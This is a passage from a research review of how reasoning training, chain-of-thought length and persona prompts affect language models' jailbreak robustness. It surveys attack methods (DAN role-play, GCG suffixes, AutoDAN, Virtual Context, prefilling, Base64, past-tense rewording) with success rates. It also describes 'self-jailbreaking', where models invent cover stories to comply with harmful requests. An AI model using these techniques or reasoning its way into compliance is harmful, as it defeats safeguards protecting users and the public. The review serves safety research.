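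DoAnythingNow is a well-known attack that tells the model to become a character without rules, so both hypotheses predict that its score will change more than the scores on other tests. It did in the 7B Instruct model, rising by 7.7 points, the most of any test. In the Think models it fell by only 4 or 5 points, while the WildJailbreak score fell by 8 to 12. DoAnythingNow has only 300 prompts, so differences of this size are weak evidence.

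A longer run of the RL stage had a much larger effect. It produced version 3.1 of Think 32B, whose ASR was 45.3% on DoAnythingNow and 28.3% on WildJailbreak, down from 79.8% and 74.4% in the first release. The model also refused 7.7% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, up from 0.3%. Some of the gain therefore comes from extra caution rather than better recognition of attacks, but a model that reached the same ASR by refusing at random would have refused far more of the harmless prompts.

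This shouldn't be credited to rewards for correct answers. Ai2's RL combined mathematics and code with precise instruction-following and general chat, and a language model scored the chat answers partly by comparing them with a reference answer. If some reference answers were refusals, the reward would have directly taught the model to refuse. The paper doesn't break down the jailbreak results by type of reward.

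However, Ai2's full list of RL settings includes no penalty for drifting from the starting model, so $\beta$ was zero in Cho and colleagues' terms. Their theory offers no protection in that case, yet the refusals of all four models survived RL largely intact or got stronger. The penalty therefore doesn't seem to be essential for preserving refusals in practice.

SFT again had a much larger effect than RL. Ai2 trained the 7B Instruct model from the Think model's SFT checkpoint. Another round of SFT, on answers without reasoning traces, cut the attack success rate on DoAnythingNow from 80.7% to 10.0%. Some of that drop may come from answering without a chain of thought, but no RL stage in the table changed any score by more than 12 points.

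SFT can reduce a model's jailbreak robustness by just as much. *Olmo 3* also reports results for OpenThinker3-7B, which learned by imitating reasoning traces, and for Qwen2.5-7B, the chat model it started from. The ASR on DoAnythingNow is 98.2% for OpenThinker3 and 41.0% for Qwen. On HarmBench, it is 73.3% for OpenThinker3 and 19.9% for Qwen. This extends Cho and colleagues' finding about SFT from direct requests to jailbreaks and fits the earlier results for R1-70B, a distilled model that also complied with plain harmful requests more often than its predecessor.

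### Evidence against Cho and colleagues

Latif and colleagues' results before and after RL are much closer to Cho and colleagues' than their overall conclusion suggests. They conclude that more reasoning made every model family they tested less safe, but they base this mainly on other comparisons, such as Think models against Instruct models, which had different training data. During the RL stage, the unsafe rate of Olmo's 7B Think model on SORRY-Bench fell from 12.2% to 7.6%, and the Instruct model's fell from 5.3% to 3.9%. On AILuminate, the Think model's rate fell from 18.2% to 15.3%, while the Instruct model's rose from 8.9% to 9.8%.

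In their data, the RL-Zero model for general requests was also trained with RL, yet it became far less safe than its base model. This does contradict a stronger reading of Cho and colleagues, in which the training method keeps a model safe. What the training rewards seems to matter more than whether a developer uses RL.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) makes the same point with rewards that a model can earn by causing harm. In one training environment, two 7B base models learned to exploit the reward in harmful ways, while chat models of the same size showed little or none of this behavior. The paper attributes the difference to earlier safety training. A model that almost never produces a harmful answer is seldom rewarded for one, much as Qwen3-1.7B produced the film quotation too rarely to learn it. The protection depends on how reliably the starting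 model refuses and on the training environment.

Neither result shows that plain rewards for correct mathematics and code make a chat model easy to jailbreak. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) lists greater susceptibility to jailbreaks among the main threats from this kind of training, but also notes that SFT on reasoning causes similar problems. In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) trained chat models to comply with harmful requests. The models rewarded for harmful answers through RL still recognized the requests as harmful, whereas those trained by SFT on harmful examples largely lost this ability.

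The missing experiment is fairly simple. Researchers would train a chat model with solid refusals by rewarding only correct answers until its reasoning improved substantially, and run the same jailbreaks before and after. Cho and colleagues' chat models hardly improved at mathematics and were not tested with jailbreaks. Olmo's were tested, but Ai2 also rewarded them for good general answers. Until someone runs the experiment, the best estimate is that outcome-based RL alone lowers a chat model's safety by a few points at most on direct requests. Its effect is much less certain for jailbreaks and for training runs as long as those at the leading companies.

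## Whether thinking before answering makes a model easier to jailbreak

Reasoning models and chat models usually differ in their weights as well as in whether they use a chain of thought. Some newer models allow a cleaner test because users can turn thinking on or off without changing the weights. On Alibaba's Qwen3 models, turning it on usually makes jailbreaks succeed more often. Thinking can't be turned off in the o1 models, but OpenAI can make them think longer, and in most of its tests this made attacks succeed less often.

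Even comparing the same model with thinking switched on and off doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of thinking, because the developer trains the model in both modes and may have taught it to refuse more thoroughly in one than in the other.

### The same weights with thinking on and off

In *The Cost of Thinking*, Yang (2026) ran four known attacks on nine models, using harmful requests from HarmBench and AdvBench, a similar collection. Thinking can be switched on or off in six of the models: four small Qwen3 models, Alibaba's larger qwen-plus and ByteDance's Doubao.

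GCG searches for an adversarial suffix. AutoDAN evolves readable jailbreak prompts, often with a fictional frame. ICA, an in-context attack, first shows the model an example of a harmful question being answered. Virtual Context uses the model's own control markers to make the attacker's text look like something the model has already written. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on AdvBench's 520 requests, first with thinking off and then with it on.

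| Attack | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 73.3 → 90.2% | 5.6 → 33.3% | 1.0 → 6.2% | 0.8 → 9.2% |
| ICA | 95.0 → 97.3% | 75.6 → 55.2% | 0.6 → 3.1% | 0.2 → 3.3% |
| AutoDAN | 82.9 → 97.1% | 91.9 → 98.1% | 49.2 → 70.8% | 22.9 → 40.2% |
| Virtual Context | 78.7 → 82.7% | 10.8 → 13.1% | 0.0 → 2.1% | 0.4 → 2.1% |

Thinking raised the attack success rate in 15 of these 16 comparisons. The exception is ICA on Qwen3-1.7B, where the rate fell by about 20 points. It also fell on HarmBench, from 62.5% to 55.5%, so the drop is probably not due to chance. ICA gets the model to copy a pattern, and thinking may interrupt the copying, but thinking didn't help the other three Qwen3 models against ICA.

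The HarmBench results mostly agree, but the AutoDAN figures for the four Qwen3 models can't count as a second test. They match the AdvBench figures to within 0.1 points even though the two sets of requests are different, so a copying error seems more likely than coincidence. Excluding those four comparisons leaves 44 across both collections for the six switchable models. Thinking raised the ASR in 37, lowered it in four and made no difference in three.

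One of the four decreases was on qwen-plus, where AutoDAN's success rate on AdvBench was 38.3% with thinking off and 29.2% with it on. Yang tested the closed models only with prompts that had already worked on the open ones, and the published percentages are consistent with samples of about 120. With samples of that size, the nine-point gap could be due to chance.

Results for the other three models can't separate the effect of thinking from the effect of different weights. Two are distilled R1 models, which always think, so Yang compared them with chat models of the same size. Attacks succeeded much more often on the distilled models. GCG, for example, succeeded 3.1% of the time on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and 86.2% on the distilled Qwen model. But the distilled models were built from models with no chat training, not from these chat models, so they may never have learned to refuse as the chat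 models do.

The last pair is DeepSeek's own "chat" and "reasoner" services. These ran V3-0324 and R1-0528, updated versions of V3 and R1 with different weights, although they look like two settings of one model. AutoDAN succeeded far more often against the reasoner than against the chat service on AdvBench (70.8% vs. 38.3%), but only slightly more often on HarmBench (72.5% vs. 70.0%). For the other attacks, success rates on the two services were within four percentage points of each other.

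Yang's scoring may also exaggerate the effect of thinking. Three language models judged each output, which counted as harmful only if all three agreed. This rule produced almost no false alarms when tested on 1,440 outputs that people had labelled. However, the sample harmful answer in the judges' instructions includes the model's chain of thought, so the judges probably read the reasoning too. If so, turning thinking on gave them a second place to find something harmful, in addition to the answer.

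A second test on Qwen3 is less exposed to this problem. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested three larger Qwen3 models on 2,000 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, using Llama-Guard to judge the answers. Switching thinking on raised the rate of harmful answers from 35.4% to 41.4% for the 8B model, from 32.3% to 35.6% for the 14B model and from 30.9% to 41.5% for the 32B model.

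These increases are much smaller than Yang's 17-point increase for Qwen3-8B under AutoDAN, though the two studies used different attacks and judging methods. The size of the 32B increase is also uncertain. In Mao and colleagues' main results, on 250 prompts from the same collection, the 32B model gave harmful answers 35.2% of the time. Still, both studies found increases, and the second found no sign that the problem goes away in its largest model.

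### More thinking time for o1

OpenAI researchers found the opposite pattern in o1-preview and o1-mini (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya et al., *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, 2025). They kept the weights fixed and varied how much reasoning effort they asked for, without training the models against the attacks or warning them what kind of attack to expect.

Many of the tests have little to do with harmful requests. In one, the model has to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore any text between two tags. The attacker controls that text and tries to make the model answer 42, the right answer plus one, or seven times the right answer. With enough thinking, the attacks' success rate fell towards zero in most of these tests. It fell in the same way when the attacker planted instructions in a web page that the model had to read.

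The jailbreak results are more relevant. The researchers combined 60 harmful requests with 35 known jailbreaks from StrongREJECT and scored only the most effective tenth of the jailbreaks for each request. Robustness rose almost steadily with thinking time. The researchers also had 40 people attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning effort, without telling them which level they faced. The attackers worked until they had 20 successful prompts per level, and the researchers then tried each level's prompts on the other four.

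| | Level 1 (lowest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

At the highest thinking level, people needed about twice as many attempts as at the lowest. There is no clear trend in between, which isn't surprising with only 20 successes per level. The bottom row probably overstates the benefit of thinking, because the prompts tried at the lowest level had already worked against longer thinking, while those tried at the highest had worked only against shorter thinking.

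More thinking did not help against every attack. One attack used another language model to rewrite harmful requests up to 25 times, drawing on the attempts that had failed. It succeeded within a few attempts at every level of thinking effort. Longer thinking also gave no clear protection against requests in the past tense, such as asking how people used to plagiarize academic work without detection. When combined with a long list of examples of compliance, past-tense requests succeeded up to 25% of the time, compared with less than 5% for the original wording.

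Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity. An attacker can often remove the harmful purpose from a request and still get relevant information, and the answer may then break no rule. This fits some cases, such as the plagiarism example, where the grader marked a fairly general answer as a failure. But the explanation is also convenient for the developer, since someone who wanted the information for a harmful purpose would still have received it. OpenAI later targeted this kind of request when training GPT-5, by judging the answer more than the apparent intent.

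Attackers can also interfere with the thinking. A "think less" prompt cut o1-mini's reasoning short and made the model easier to attack, though it worked less well on o1-preview. At a given level of effort, though, attacks usually succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in cases with reasoning of typical length. Zaremba and colleagues call this "nerd sniping" and suggest that the model gets stuck in unproductive loops.

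More reasoning effort can help on average even if the longest chains of thought have a poor record, because the average compares effort settings, while the record of long chains compares prompts within one setting. The same distinction matters for Yang's finding that harmful outputs came with longer reasoning. A refusal can end the reasoning early, while a detailed harmful answer takes planning, so the decision to comply may cause the longer reasoning rather than result from it.

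### Whether anyone can read the reasoning

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025), Wu, Xiang and colleagues repeated OpenAI's experiment on 12 open reasoning models, including distilled R1 models, Qwen3 models and Microsoft's Phi series. They controlled the length of the reasoning by setting a budget of 100 to 16,000 tokens (short pieces of text). When a model reached its budget, they inserted the marker that ends its thinking and the words "Final Answer:". When it was about to stop early, they inserted "Wait," to make it continue.

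Longer thinking helped these models follow explicit instructions to resist an attack. QwQ-32B ignored instructions planted in its input about 35% of the time with the shortest thinking budget and 75% with the longest. It kept a password secret about 60% of the time with the shortest budget and 80% with the longest. But more thinking made almost no difference on the plainly harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, where Qwen3-8B refused about 70% at every budget.

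These results concern only the final answers. Wu and colleagues then looked for harmful content in the chains of thought and found that longer reasoning made the models less safe. On SORRY-Bench, the share of requests with safe reasoning fell by 20–40% as the budget grew. They offer a simple argument for why this should happen. If each token has at least a small probability $p$ of revealing something harmful, whatever came before it, the probability that a chain of $L$ tokens reveals something is at least

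$$1-(1-p)^L$$

If each token has a probability $p = 0.0001$ of introducing harmful text, the chance that a chain of thought contains any is 1% for 100 tokens and about 80% for 16,000. The argument is sound if $p$ is constant, but in real reasoning it probably isn't. Once a model has decided to refuse, the next thousand tokens may carry almost no risk. Even without a constant $p$, a longer chain contains at least as much harmful text as its own beginning.

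OpenAI hides o1's raw chain of thought, so it was reasonable for Zaremba and colleagues to score only the answers. Users can read the reasoning of open models such as Qwen3 and R1, so it matters too. In DeepSeek's HarmBench test, the reasoning accounted for most of the gap between R1 and V3.

Hiding the reasoning solves only part of the problem. Some models use tools while they think, so a planted instruction can cause harm before the model answers. Wu and colleagues simulated this by telling open models that they could call outside services while reasoning. Phi-4-reasoning resisted every planted instruction with a reasoning budget of 100 tokens, but only about 87% of them with 8,000. Hidden reasoning can also leak. In a public competition, people got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal their reasoning at least ten times each in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

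Visibility can't fully explain the disagreement, because Mao and colleagues judged answers and still found that thinking made Qwen3 less safe. Their result and the flat line in Wu and colleagues' test can both be right, because Wu and colleagues never switched thinking off. Their shortest setting still allowed 100 tokens of reasoning, enough to produce a justification for answering. Whether a model thinks at all may matter much more than whether it thinks for 1,000 tokens or 10,000.

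### How models talk themselves into complying

*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) describes a model that is asked for a plan to steal customers' credit card details from a shop. The model recognizes the problem, then supposes that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, and helps, although the user never mentioned security work. Yong and Bach call this *self-jailbreaking* because the model invents the kind of cover story that an attacker would normally have to supply. Excuses like this appear in many chains of thought. In other cases, the model decides that the question is hypothetical, that it is for a story, or that the act may be legal somewhere.

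Nine reasoning models with between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters were tested on StrongREJECT's 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreak added. The models, which had learned to reason from mathematics, code or science problems, gave harmful answers 60–95% of the time, compared with less than 5% for the chat models tested alongside them. In roughly 20–60% of the reasoning models' harmful answers, the chain of thought contained at least one self-jailbreaking sentence, in which the model talked itself into complying.

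The judge, GPT-5, counted an answer as harmful if it contained even one useful detail. Yong and Bach also limited thinking to 500 tokens, which could have cut off some models before they reached a refusal. For the distilled R1 models, the comparison has the same flaw as Yang's. The cleanest cases are the s1.1 models, which other researchers made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5 chat models on only 1,000 worked problems. Yong and Bach searched those problems for typical excuses, such as "maybe the user" and "hypothetical", and found none of the frequent ones, so the models did not simply copy the habit of making these excuses.

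Forgetting what is harmful can't explain the results either. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the model correctly identified the request as harmful or illegal in its chain of thought. The models also answered correctly 95–99% of the time when Yong and Bach asked them whether each request was safe.

Mao and colleagues found the same pattern under jailbreaks. In nearly 80% of the unsafe cases they analyzed, and 93.7% of R1's, the model had first identified the danger. In 57–59% of these cases, depending on the model, it then concluded that a warning was enough and answered anyway. This was more common than reinterpreting the request as innocent, which happened in 37–41%. Faulty logic accounted for the rest.

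Yang reports that about 80% of harmful outputs contained language typical of refusals, and takes this as a sign that the models recognized the requests as harmful. But the list of phrases includes "never", "is not" and "I must", which could appear in almost any long answer, so this is weaker evidence than the mention of educational purposes in about a third of the harmful outputs.

### What happens inside the model

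An excuse in the chain of thought may cause a model to comply, or it may only accompany a decision the model would have made anyway. To investigate this in s1.1-7B, Yong and Bach measured its internal activity along two directions, one for compliance and one for how harmful the request seems. They found each direction by giving the original Qwen model opposite instructions, such as to always help or always decline, and comparing its internal states. A model's position along each direction shows how strong that tendency is.

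Yong and Bach scored the original Qwen model and its fine-tuned version, s1.1-7B, for compliance on harmful requests. They measured this at the last token of the prompt, before s1.1-7B had written any reasoning. Qwen scored strongly negative and s1.1-7B strongly positive. Part of the change must therefore be in the weights, because fine-tuning had made the model more inclined to help even before it wrote a justification.

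The excuses still seem to have an effect of their own. In 102 cases that people had checked, a self-jailbreaking sentence raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered the perceived harm by 2.9. When Yong and Bach made the model rewrite that sentence until it contained no excuse, the changes were close to zero (−0.2 and +0.1). Everything before the sentence was identical, so the difference came from the sentence's content. Pushing the model's internal state back towards "harmful" after an excuse made refusals more common.

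Yong and Bach separated the effect of reasoning text from that of the model's weights more directly. They added excuses written by s1.1-7B to harmful requests and gave them to the original Qwen chat model, which had received no reasoning training. The excuses jailbroke that model and one from another family, so reasoning text can weaken refusals without any change to the weights. This is not quite the same as a model doing its own reasoning, because the excuses were part of the user's prompt.

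Yong and Bach describe the trained model as having a "more compliant persona", but their example looks more like the usual assistant with lower standards than a different character. When asked for help with a white supremacist website, s1.1-7B writes in its reasoning that it is "a responsible AI assistant", then that the user may be a student, and gives instructions. In terms of the earlier formula, the assistant has become more likely to help.

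### A small amount of safety training

If reasoning training on harmless problems makes models more likely to comply with harmful requests, adding a few safety problems might prevent it. Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B from the original Qwen model, using the same 1,000 problems plus 50 examples of careful reasoning about harmful requests. They did the same with a Llama model. The first row of the table gives the ASR for plain harmful requests, and the other rows give it for jailbreaks. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer.

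| Test | Qwen, no safety examples | Qwen, 50 examples | Llama, no safety examples | Llama, 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, plain | 80.2% | 4.9% | 81.7% | 8.1% |
| With adaptive attack | 85.4% | 14.3% | 87.2% | 16.7% |
| In the past tense | 88.6% | 16.8% | 89.4% | 17.2% |
| With prefilling | 92.1% | 14.6% | 93.8% | 14.4% |
| WildJailbreak | 90.7% | 19.7% | 94.1% | 24.6% |

The Qwen model's scores on mathematics and science did not fall. Fifty safety examples cut the ASR on plain requests by 75 points, which suggests that the fine-tuning had preserved most of what the model needed in order to refuse. The ASR on WildJailbreak was harder to reduce. Using all 1,000 of the available safety examples lowered the Llama model's rate there only a little further, to 21.4%. The examples contained plain harmful requests and no jailbreaks, so the model had little practice at recognizing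 disguised requests.

About 37% of the repaired model's safe outputs still contained a self-jailbreaking sentence, an excuse for complying, but the model refused anyway. Its compliance score had dropped, so an excuse that would have made s1.1-7B comply was no longer enough.

Mao and colleagues had Qwen3 models rewrite the parts of their chains of thought where they made excuses for overriding their own warnings, and then trained the models on the result. For the 32B model, the rate of harmful answers on WildJailbreak fell from 35.2% to 3.2%, while its score on AIME 2024 stayed at about 82%. They also tried leaving the bad reasoning in and adding a correction after it. With this method, the 8B model's rate of harmful answers was 8.0% when it trained only on the correction and the answer, and 22.4% when it also learned to reproduce the bad reasoning.

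### What would reconcile the results

There is a theoretical case for expecting thinking to help. Lu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Really Reduce Harmfulness from Jailbreaking?*, consider all the content that an attack might draw out of a model and that the model regards as safe. Let $V$ be the share of this content that people would call dangerous, and $D$ the average harm that the dangerous part does, which grows with its detail. The expected harm is

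$$H = V \times D$$

Each reasoning step gives the model another chance to recognize content as dangerous, so jailbreaks succeed less often. But reasoning also makes answers more detailed, so each successful jailbreak does more harm. This fits the finding that DeepSeek's R1 wrote more persuasive phishing messages than V3. If the success rate falls from 40% to 25% while the harm per successful jailbreak doubles from 1 to 2, the expected harm per attempt rises from 0.4 to 0.5.

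The prediction that $V$ falls depends on Lu and colleagues' assumption that a second look only moves content from "safe" to "dangerous", and that the content it moves is more dangerous than average. In self-jailbreaking, a second look moves content from "dangerous" to "safe". The argument therefore holds only for models that use their reasoning to find problems with a request rather than reasons to help.

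The main difference between o1 and the open models is probably that deliberative alignment trained the o-series to use its chain of thought to check requests against safety rules. Zaremba and colleagues write that for a model to respond safely under attack, it must be able to tell instructions from other text, there must be rules, it must know them, and it must be able to apply them to unfamiliar cases. Their experiments show that more thinking can help with the last of these, but they leave the other three open. A model that learned to reason from mathematics problems may not have a clear set of rules to apply, and more time to think may not give it one.

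The best evidence for this comes from a defence that Yang tested on the same models. Without changing the weights, Yang added to the prompt the marker that starts the model's thinking, followed by a promise to check first whether the request is safe and to refuse if it isn't. AutoDAN's success rate on Qwen3-8B was 22.9% with thinking off, 40.2% with ordinary thinking and 0% with thinking that began with this promise. On Qwen3-0.6B the promise made no real difference (97.1% and 97.0%), perhaps because a model that small can't carry out the check. Yang did not measure whether the larger models also began to refuse harmless requests, so some of the gain could come from over-caution.

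McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) generalize the idea in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*. They propose that extra computation at answer time helps most when training has already prepared the model for similar attacks. They tested this on models that read images, by making tiny pixel changes that push the model towards an output the attacker has chosen. An instruction to ignore the text in the image made the most robust model much harder to attack but the least robust one easier to attack. A reasoning model gained little from longer thinking until they had trained its image component to withstand such changes. Altered pixels are very different from a cover story in words, so these results support the idea only by analogy.

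The results also depend on the type of test. Zaremba and colleagues got their strongest results where the right behavior was unambiguous, such as when the model had to ignore certain text. Wu and colleagues also found large gains there, in open models without o1's safety training. Both found little or no benefit on at least some sets of harmful requests. Their findings therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. The main conflict is over jailbreaks, where longer thinking helped o1 resist StrongREJECT's attacks, but any thinking made Qwen3 more vulnerable.

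Newer models seem closer to o1 in this respect. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) found that more reasoning effort made models better at refusing harmful goals that were not stated outright, although they still gave some unsafe answers.

None of these studies tested the explanation directly. A good test would start with a model whose thinking can be turned on and off and train two copies on the same problems, adding safety reasoning to the training of only one. Researchers would then run the same jailbreaks on both copies with thinking on and off, and judge only the final answers. If the explanation is right, thinking should lower the ASR of the copy trained with safety reasoning and raise the other's. Yong and Bach already have two such copies, but they did not report how either behaves with thinking off.

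## Attacks that give the model a persona to play

A jailbreak may succeed because the model answers as a character that has no limits, because it is talked into helping in its usual role, or because the prompt is so strange that refusal training has no effect. The attack success rate (ASR) counts all three equally, though only the first provides much evidence about persona range. In the closest available test, attacks that assign a character show one of the smallest differences between reasoning and chat models, even though a wider persona range should affect these attacks most.

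### Three routes to a successful jailbreak

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) attributes jailbreaks to two causes, *competing objectives* and *mismatched generalization*. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes these objectives conflict. Wei and colleagues classify the "Do Anything Now" (DAN) role-play prompt under competing objectives, because its detailed instructions for playing a character exploit the training to follow instructions. Mismatched generalization occurs because pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A model may learn to read Base64, a way of encoding text, without learning to refuse harmful requests written in it.

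This account explains why safety training fails, but not which persona gives the answer. Competing objectives cover a prompt that installs a new character and also one that merely bans the usual words of a refusal, which leaves the assistant in place. For persona range, it is more useful to sort successful attacks by what happens to the assistant:

| Route | What happens | What it implies about persona range | Signs in a transcript |
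|---|---|---|---|
| Change of character | The model speaks and decides as an assigned character without the assistant's limits | The prompt reached another persona | The character's voice and motives |
| Persuasion | The assistant concludes that the request is acceptable | Little, since the assistant itself has become more willing | An excuse about the user or the task |
| Gap in refusal training | The model handles an unusual prompt as an ordinary task | Little, since the refusals just don't cover this input | No character, no excuse and often no mention of danger |

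In the earlier formula for the ASR, a change of character raises $P(k \mid \text{attack})$ for some persona $k$ other than the assistant. Persuasion and gaps in refusal training instead raise $P(\text{help} \mid k, \text{attack})$ for the assistant persona. Self-jailbreaking is a form of persuasion in which the model generates the excuse itself. Yong and Bach found it in reasoning models trained only with RL as well as in distilled ones, so imitation training isn't its only cause.

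Models can resist one kind of attack and be vulnerable to another. Wei and colleagues tested about 30 attacks with 32 harmful requests. The best role-play prompt worked 97% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 75% on GPT-4 and never on Anthropic's Claude v1.3. Encoding the requests in Base64 worked 3% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly failed to understand them, 34% on GPT-4 and 38% on Claude v1.3. Greater capability therefore made models vulnerable to an encoding their refusal training did not cover, even as role-play became less effective.

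Claude v1.3 refused even a harmless request inside a role-play prompt, so it was rejecting the role as well as harmful content. Wei and colleagues report that its failure rate under role-play was zero, though their own results show one such attack working on about 3 of the 32 requests. Despite this strong resistance to role-play, the model was still easy to jailbreak, since at least one of their attacks succeeded for every request.

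### Telling the routes apart

Chains of thought often include a reason for complying, which makes the routes to compliance easier to identify in reasoning models. For *HarmThoughts*, Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,018 harmful or partly harmful chains of thought from QwQ-32B, OpenThinker-7B and two distilled R1 models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then gave each of the 56,931 sentences one of 16 labels, using human-labeled sentences as examples.

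Three of the labels match the routes well. "Persona adoption" (406 sentences) means that the model takes on a role that bypasses its limits, which changes who is speaking. "Intent rationalization" (780 sentences) gives the user an innocent motive, which changes who is asking. "Constraint reframing" (660 sentences) recasts the task as acceptable, for example as education. The last two are signs of persuasion, and together they outnumbered signs of a new character by about 3.5 to 1.

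That ratio doesn't show how often each route succeeds, because a model can adopt a character in one sentence and keep it for the next fifty. Many of the requests were also plain ones that assigned no character.

About 70% of the chains that reached harmful content had no caution, excuse or change of role in the five sentences before it. Some of these cases may reflect gaps in refusal training, and in others the model may have adopted a character earlier. But three of the four models learned to reason by imitation, which tends to weaken refusals, so many of the cases may reflect a weak tendency to refuse. Kakkar and colleagues also checked that the labels fit reasoning elicited from ordinary chat models, so the same count could be made on a chat model and its reasoning successor. That comparison would be much more informative about the role of personas.

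Even when the voice clearly changes, the assistant may still be deciding what the character says. Measurements inside the model might help show whether it is. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies an internal feature that responds more strongly to persona jailbreaks than to other kinds. Given one prompt of each kind, the feature is stronger for the persona jailbreak 93% of the time. But this test classifies prompts, so it shows that the model detected a request to play a character, not that it adopted the character. The paper also notes that not all jailbreaks change the character, since some ask for harmful advice as historical research or as part of a story.

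*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) measures the answers of a model fine-tuned to have an evil persona, and finds that successful persona jailbreaks activated an "evil" direction while failed direct requests did not. The two groups differ in both whether the prompt used a persona and whether the attack worked, so the comparison can't show which difference explains the activation. Failed persona jailbreaks would have been a useful control.

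A new character may not be clearly distinct from a more willing assistant. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) pushed the internal state of Llama-3.1-8B towards a "compliant" persona. The model's refusals of 313 harmful requests fell from 97.4% to 1.6%, but only 42% of the outputs were real compliance, and 56% were degenerate, often incoherent text. Removing the compliant direction at the layer where it had been added brought refusals back to 96.8%, but this mostly cancels the intervention. Removing it two layers later brought them back to 85.9%, which is better evidence that the persona direction was suppressing the refusals.

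The compliant direction was also nearly unrelated to the direction that separates the default assistant from other characters (a cosine similarity of 0.10, where 1 means identical). So the "compliant persona" looks more like an assistant with fewer limits than a departure from the assistant. Zhong and Li tested only two small chat models, and reasoning models may behave differently.

Another possible test is to remind a model to think about safety before it answers, which should bring back refusals if its judgement is intact. Kabir and Tiganj tried this on models that they had trained to comply with harmful requests, scoring harmfulness from 1 to 5. In Qwen, the reminder cut the score from 5.0 to 1.0 for the model trained with RL, but only from 4.8 to 4.1 for the one trained with SFT. In Llama, it cut both scores by nearly half, so the test separated the two kinds of failure only in Qwen.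 Kabir and Tiganj changed the models' weights rather than the prompt, and a model playing a character might react differently.

### The role-play results of Krishna and colleagues

Krishna and colleagues' study includes the most direct test of persona attacks on reasoning and chat models. They ran 17 role-play probes, mostly versions of DAN, on three pairs of models. The table compares the results with those of two attacks that assign no stable character. Each cell gives the attack success rate (ASR) for the chat model, then the reasoning model.

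| Pair | Role-play | Adversarial suffix | Tree of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 26.0 → 26.2% | 0.0 → 47.4% | 3.7 → 81.5% |
| Llama 3.3 and Nemotron | 59.6 → 65.9% | 23.1 → 0.0% | 48.1 → 25.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder and QwQ-32B | 26.1 → 31.3% | 0.0 → 42.3% | 40.7 → 81.5% |

Role-play attacks worked slightly more often on the reasoning model in all three pairs, by 3.9 points on average. Krishna and colleagues suggest that reasoning models sometimes follow the role because they rationalize doing so. If so, some of these attacks worked by persuading the model rather than by changing its character.

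Differences this small could easily be noise. If each of the three samples per probe were a single answer, each model would have 51 answers, and the standard error of the difference between two models would be about 9 points. Most of the published rates don't match a whole number of successes out of 51, so some probes probably contain several prompts and the real number of answers is larger. But answers to near-copies of one prompt are hardly independent. All three differences point the same way, but that would happen one time in four even if reasoning made no difference.

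The paired models also differ in ways other than reasoning training. Llama 3.3 has 70 billion parameters and Nemotron has 49 billion, and the Qwen chat model is specialized for code. V3 and R1 are the best-matched pair, and their role-play rates are nearly identical.

It is also unclear what counts as a success here. Krishna and colleagues used garak's automatic detectors to judge whether a model had fully complied, and they don't report how often people agreed with the detectors. This matters more for role-play than for most attacks, because a model might adopt the character's name and manner but give no harmful help, or it might give harmful help in its ordinary voice. A detector that checks for the character's style would count the first case, and one that checks for the absence of a refusal could count both. The first case is more interesting for studying persona range, but a single attack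 success rate can't separate the two.

The other two attacks don't give the model a fixed role to play. An adversarial suffix assigns no character, and the tree of attacks may only pass through a fictional setting. On these attacks, R1 and QwQ were 41 to 78 points more vulnerable than their chat counterparts. If a wider persona range were the main reason these reasoning models are easier to jailbreak, role-play should have produced the largest differences, but it produced the smallest. Persuasion or gaps in refusal training fit this result better.

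A reasonable counterargument is that DAN prompts had been public for about two years when R1 came out, and developers may have trained their models to refuse them. V3 and R1 resisted about three-quarters of the role-play attempts, perhaps because they recognized the prompts, and might do much worse with a character they had never seen. The Llama pair also fits the widening hypothesis, since Nemotron was over 20 points more robust than Llama 3.3 to both of the other attacks but 6 points less robust to role-play. However, with so few samples, the 6-point difference is only weak evidence.

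Chat models aren't consistently more robust to attacks that don't assign a character, either. Ying and colleagues built their jailbreak set from invented scenarios, prompts that get the model to begin its reply agreeably, and indirect instructions. R1 was somewhat more robust than V3 on these prompts.

### Other side-by-side tests

*Persona Non Grata* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested personalities rather than characters that claim to have no rules. Each model was given a personality in its system prompt, such as one low in conscientiousness and agreeableness, and then sent harmful requests. On four standard models, the average ASR was 17.3% for Llama-3.1-8B, 25.2% and 28.9% for two sizes of Qwen3.5, and 31.6% for Gemma-3-27B. On two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and the 32B distilled R1, it was 15–18%.

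The reasoning models did about as well as the best standard model or slightly better, whereas the small differences in Krishna and colleagues' role-play results went the other way. But none of the six models is paired with its own predecessor. Li and colleagues also used 25 personalities on the standard models and only 10 on the reasoning models, so the averages cover different sets. A model's rate with a persona is also hard to interpret without its rate with no persona. For Llama, that baseline was 3.3%, so the personalities added about 14 points.

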